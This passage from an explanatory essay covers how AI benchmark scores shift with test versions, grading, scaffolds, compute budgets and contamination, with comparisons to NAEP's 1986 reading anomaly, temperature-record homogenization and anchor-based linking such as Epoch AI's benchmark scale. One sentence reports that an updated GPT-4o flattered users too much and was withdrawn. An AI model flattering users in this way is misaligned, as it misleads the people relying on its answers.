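| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

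No single correction would make the two versions comparable. Subtracting the average fall of 20 points from every old score would put Opus 5.5 about 11 points too low and Kimi K3 more than 6 points too high. The ranking changed too, with SWE-2 dropping from third to sixth. SWE-2 may have been better adapted to the old tasks, or it may handle large changes to software less well. The figures don't show how much of each fall came from the new tasks and how much from the stricter grading. Changing the grading can change scores by itself, as the strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified showed.

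Prompts and tools can change a score even more. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables four companies published with their new models in one week of September. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Both tables put Opus 5 ahead, but a reader who took the Opus 5 score from Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 Sol score from Meta would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead by about 20 points.

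Companies do combine figures in this way. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Google's table gave Opus 5 a score of 75.4%, copied from Anthropic's announcement, while Meta's table gave it 68.3%. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark's version, the software around the model (the scaffold), the tools, the budgets or the scoring, but the companies published too little for outsiders to tell which. The effect of the scaffold alone is clearer in Inkling's results on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, which varied by more than seven points between scaffolds.

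A system's score also depends on how much computation it may spend on each question. In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model o3 on its abstract visual puzzles. The model solved 41% of them at the low effort setting and 53% at the medium one. Four months earlier, a preview version of o3 had solved 76%, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI later released, and it had generated six answers per puzzle instead of one. The fall from 76% to 53% therefore reflects changes in both the model and the effort, and a reader who saw only the name "o3" would not know about either change.

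Companies also replace models that people are already using. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 without changing its name, found that the new version flattered users too much, and withdrew it within days. A score for "GPT-4o" from that week is hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

Some benchmark scores also depend on which people take part. METR reported in 2025 that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a software project as its maintainers did. If METR replaced maintainers' times with contractors' times throughout its suite, every AI system's time horizon would grow by a similar factor. Arena's scores depend on who visits the site and what they ask, so a change in visitors can alter a model's score even if no model has changed.

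### The reading test of 1986

American education officials faced this problem in 1987, when they analyzed the latest results of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of students aged 9, 13 and 17. Reading scores appeared to have dropped sharply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. NAEP's director did not believe the drop was real, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). Scores for 13-year-olds looked normal, and neither state officials nor the publishers of other reading tests had seen a similar decline.

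The staff first looked for mistakes, and *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Staff also considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing had upset the students, but this produced no explanation.

That left the test itself. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, list what NAEP had changed between 1984 and 1986:

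- It reused reading passages and questions but put them in different groups and positions.
- It combined reading with mathematics and science in the same booklet, where it had previously combined reading with writing.
- It allowed one or two more minutes for each group of questions and added questions to fill the time.
- It changed the color of the ink, the length of the lines and the way students marked their answers.

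Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that a government panel found further differences. In 1986, students had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, so the panel suspected that the changes had mainly affected weaker students. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading specialist and one of the panel's 15 members, thought instead that the decline was real and blamed a shift away from phonics, the teaching of reading through the sounds of letters. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

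The existing data could not settle the dispute, because the students and the test had changed at the same time. NAEP therefore ran an experiment in 1988, now known as a bridge study, in which it drew two random samples of students at each age. One sample took the test exactly as NAEP had given it in 1984, and the other took the 1986 version. Since the two samples were equivalent, any difference between their scores beyond chance had to come from the test.

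Suppose the average was 290 with the old procedure in 1984 and 278 with the new one in 1986. If, in 1988, one sample averaged 290 with the old procedure and another averaged 282 with the new one, the new procedure would lower scores by 8 points. Of the 12 points lost between 1984 and 1986, 8 would then have come from the procedure and 4 from the students. This calculation assumes that the procedure affected students in 1986 as much as it did in 1988.

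A few apparently harmless revisions to the procedure changed scores by 2 to 8 points, depending on age, or 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. Mazzeo and von Davier note that the larger effects exceeded every change in reading scores that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

The final report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), attributed only part of the fall to changes in the test. According to Rothman (1990) in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, it found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988. It considered the new context of the old questions the most likely cause of the rest of the fall. But the experiment compared two complete packages, so it could not show which revision was responsible. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Officials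 again withheld the 1986 results.

AI researchers can run better bridge studies than NAEP could. NAEP could not give its new test to the 17-year-olds of 1984, who had grown up, but AI researchers can run the same stored model on both versions of a test. The FrontierCode comparison did this, but it changed the tasks and the grading together, so their effects cannot be separated. Running each system under all four combinations of old and new tasks and grading would separate them, provided that graders can apply both sets of criteria to both sets of tasks.

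### Breaks in temperature records

Climate scientists usually have no bridge study, because nobody ran the old and new instruments side by side. When a weather station moves from a town to an airfield, its readings may drop permanently by half a degree. In *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012) point out that such errors can be as large as the climate changes scientists want to measure. Station records list only some of the causes.

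A standard solution, which Menne and Williams (2009) describe in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, relies on the fact that neighboring stations have much the same weather. The program subtracts one station's monthly temperatures from another's and looks for sudden shifts in the difference. Take three stations with these average differences before and after 1985:

| Pair | Before 1985 | After 1985 |
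|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1.0°C | 0.5°C |
| A minus C | 2.0°C | 1.5°C |
| B minus C | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |

Both differences that involve A fell by half a degree, while the difference between B and C stayed the same, so the change came from station A. Subtracting half a degree from A's earlier readings makes its record consistent. *An automatized homogenization procedure via pairwise comparisons* explains that the main advantage of comparing stations in pairs is that it doesn't require a perfectly reliable station as the standard.

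The method cannot detect an error that affects every station equally at the same time. If all three stations had switched in the same month to a thermometer that reads half a degree low, none of the differences between them would have changed. This matters in practice because Menne, Williams and Vose found that the largest errors in the US record came from two widespread changes. Observers began reading their thermometers at a different time of day, and many stations replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones. Scientists could correct for these partly because stations did not all change at once and often recorded when they did. Even so, an earlier version of the US record had apparently overcorrected for the new thermometers.

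An AI tester can use the same idea by rerunning a few unchanged systems every month. If one system's score falls while the others stay level, something about that system or its setup has changed. If all of them fall together, the cause is probably the benchmark or the software that runs it.

### Linking two versions of a test

Test makers cannot keep the same items forever, but they carry some over from one version to the next. They use these shared items, called anchors, to put scores from both versions on one scale, a process called linking.

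Suppose system P took a 100-item test in spring and system Q took a revised version in autumn. The two versions share 40 items, called anchors, and the other 60 are different.

| | Anchors right (of 40) | Other items right (of 60) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, spring version | 28 | 42 | 70% |
| Q, autumn version | 32 | 30 | 62% |

Q has the lower score but did better on the anchors. The Rasch model from the previous section, in which ability minus difficulty equals the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, puts both results on a common scale. For simplicity, this example assumes that all the anchors are equally difficult and that all 60 new items are equally difficult, though the two groups may differ in difficulty.

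1. Set the difficulty of the anchors at 0, which fixes the scale.
2. Estimate each system's ability from the anchors. P got 70% right, so its ability is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. Q got 80% right, so its ability is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$.
3. Estimate the difficulty of the new items. Q got half of them right, so their difficulty equals Q's ability, 1.39.
4. Predict how P would have done on the new items. Its chance on each is $1/(1+e^{1.39-0.85})$, or about 37%, which gives 22 of 60.

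With its 28 anchors, P would have scored about 50% on the autumn version. Q is therefore about 12 points ahead on that version, although its published score is 8 points lower than P's.

With 40 anchors, the estimated difference of 0.54 in ability has a standard error of about 0.52, so the true difference could easily be zero. With 400 anchors and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to 0.17. The National Academies, which advise the US government, warn that any link between different tests is an estimate with some error.

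Large surveys differ in how many anchors they use. Between 2005 and 2007, NAEP kept 70% to 77% of its groups of reading and mathematics questions. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, based its reading trends on only 28 of the 141 items it had used in 2000. Mazzeo and von Davier recommended more anchors for PISA but knew of no research showing how many are enough.

Linking also requires the old and new items to measure the same construct. If the anchors are short programming exercises and the new items are week-long projects, P's results on the exercises are weak evidence of how well P would do on the projects. The prediction of 22 right answers could then be far off, no matter how many anchors there were.

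Anchors must stay equally difficult, and keeping their wording identical doesn't guarantee this. Students' results on NAEP's old passages changed in 1986 because of what surrounded those passages. For AI systems, an anchor can become easier if the autumn test allows more time or lets systems search the internet. Test makers therefore check each anchor and drop those whose difficulty changes. Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that in 1994 NAEP's analysts treated 3 of the 195 items in its long-term reading test as new because those items no longer seemed to function as before.

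Finally, an item has to be equally difficult for all test-takers of equal ability. If Q's developer had trained Q heavily on the type of problem in the anchors, those problems would be easier for Q than for other systems of equal ability. Comparisons between people and models also need this property, which is called measurement invariance.

### How contaminated anchors spoil the scale

Anchors are old items by definition, so later systems are more likely to have been trained on them. Suppose Q is no better than P and would get 28 anchors right if it had not memorized any answers. It has memorized some, so it gets 36 right. It gets 30 of the 60 new items right, as P would have done.

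Linking now puts Q's ability at $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$, which is 1.35 too high. Because Q appears strong but got only half of the new items right, the calculation also puts their difficulty at 2.20 instead of 0.85. It therefore predicts that P would get 12 of them right, when the correct number is 30.

The error then affects estimates for systems that have memorized nothing. If a third system of the same ability takes only the new items and gets half of them right, its estimated ability is also 2.20. The scale shows a large advance since spring, although all three systems have the same ability.

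Testers can notice this if only some systems have seen the anchors, because the difficulty of the anchors relative to the new items will differ between systems that have seen them and systems that haven't. If every recent system has seen them, this difference won't appear. Keeping the anchors secret reduces the risk. A better safeguard is to run old models on the new items, since a model cannot have memorized items written after its training ended. The two versions are then linked by shared systems instead of shared items.

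### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part. The model is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

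where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This is close to the Rasch model, but it uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to single items, which many developers don't publish. A computer searches for the values that come closest to the observed scores.

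Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, for which the formula gives expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

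The method depends on models that were tested on several benchmarks. Suppose one group of models was tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones. Adding the same amount, however large, to every capability and difficulty in the second group would not change any predicted score, so the data would not show how the groups compare. One model tested on both sets would fix the distance between the groups, but not whether a one-point difference in capability means the same in each. Fixing that as well takes at least two shared models of different capability. To get enough overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A looser rule gave similar results but more implausible estimates for individual models.

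The best models improved by an estimated 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of repeated runs that each left out a random part of the benchmarks, so the overall trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks.

Estimates for individual models are less reliable, because a single number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a picture was taken. The scale is also affected by the differences in procedure described above. Results from outside Epoch AI came from different scaffolds, and where a model had several results under different settings, the researchers used the highest. A better scaffold or a larger budget therefore raises the estimate of a model's capability.

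A change in testing practice could look like a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tried their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

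### Could Epoch AI's test detect tuning?

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to check whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks had inflated capability estimates. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading AI companies had ever reported a score on it. To compare tests of similar difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine of them optimized-for and ten not. They estimated the models' capabilities from each set separately, including the same benchmark, the anchor, in both estimates to fix the scale. They repeated the comparison with different anchors.

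Capability estimates averaged 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. The paper calls this a sixth of a year (two months) of progress, although at 0.55 units a year it is closer to two and a half months. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, and the result was not statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37).

This is weak evidence that tuning has had little effect. The two sets contain only nine and ten benchmarks, and the definition that separates them is crude. A company can report a score without having tuned for the benchmark, and it can train on a type of task without reporting scores on every test of that type. Both cases put benchmarks in the wrong set, which makes the sets more alike and hides a real difference.

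The test could not have detected tuning that helps equally on all benchmarks. Suppose a model gains $t$ units on every benchmark because its developer trained it on the usual formats of AI tests. Its scores then depend on $C_m+t-D_b$, and the calculation cannot separate $C_m$ from $t$. The estimated capability is $C_m+t$ on both sets of benchmarks, so the difference between them is zero, however large $t$ is.

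The test can miss tuning even when it affects only the optimized-for benchmarks. Suppose tuning raises every model's performance on those benchmarks by half a unit. If the anchor is one of the other benchmarks, the optimized-for benchmarks appear half a unit easier and the estimated capabilities stay the same. If the anchor is itself optimized-for, its difficulty is fixed at 0, so every capability rises by half a unit in both estimates. In either case, the difference between the two estimates is zero.

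Tuning that helps some models more than others is easier to find, but averaging over all models is a poor way to detect it, because the common anchor keeps the average capability in the two estimates close together, at least for models that have taken the anchor. Comparing the gap between the estimates model by model would be more informative. For example, it could show whether the gap is larger for models from companies that advertise their scores on a benchmark than for models from companies that ignore it.

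Detecting tuning that affects every benchmark in a collection requires evidence from outside it. Epoch AI's capability estimates explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. However, METR's tasks, like Epoch's benchmarks, are self-contained and automatically graded, so the same tuning could raise both measures. New kinds of tasks or results from actual work would be a stronger check.

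### Frozen tests and renewed tests

Since the 1980s, NAEP has measured change with both a long-term test that stays nearly the same and a main test that it updates as teaching changes. The long-term test allows comparisons back to the early 1970s, but its content becomes outdated. According to Haertel, who chaired the 1988 panel, the first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. NAEP ended the long-term science test after 1999 because much of its content was out of date.

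Where the two tests cover the same years, their trends differ slightly. Both trends could be right, because the tests measure different things, and *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress* (Campbell, 1996) warns readers not to compare their results directly. A decline on the old test may mean that students know less, or that schools have stopped teaching material that is no longer needed.

AI benchmarks go out of date much faster than tests for students. A frozen test is of little use once the best systems solve nearly all of it, which Ho and colleagues say usually happens within months or years. A published AI test can also end up in the training data of every later model, whereas students don't pass the questions on to the next generation. A frozen AI test therefore has to stay secret and contain items far too hard for current systems.

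Renewed tests avoid these problems but need a new link each time, and the errors add up across links. In the earlier example, one link with 400 anchors had a standard error of 0.17. After ten such independent links, the standard error is about 0.5, as large as for a single link with 40 anchors. Systematic errors grow faster. If slightly contaminated anchors exaggerate progress by 0.05 at every link, ten links exaggerate it by 0.5, and larger tests would not reduce this error.

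People who only want to know which current system is best can run every system on the newest version under the same procedure and ignore old scores, so they don't need linking. Claims about progress over several years require either a frozen test or reliable links between versions. Claims about an ability such as programming require a test that is updated to some extent, because what people expect of a programmer changes.

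A benchmark can serve all three purposes if its organizers keep a secret core unchanged, renew the rest, and run several old systems on every new version. They can also use new items for long-term trends only after those items have appeared in two consecutive tests, as NAEP's investigators advised after 1986. All this costs money, and developers would have to keep old models available. By the end of 2016, officials had twice postponed the next round of NAEP's own unchanged test, mainly for budget reasons.
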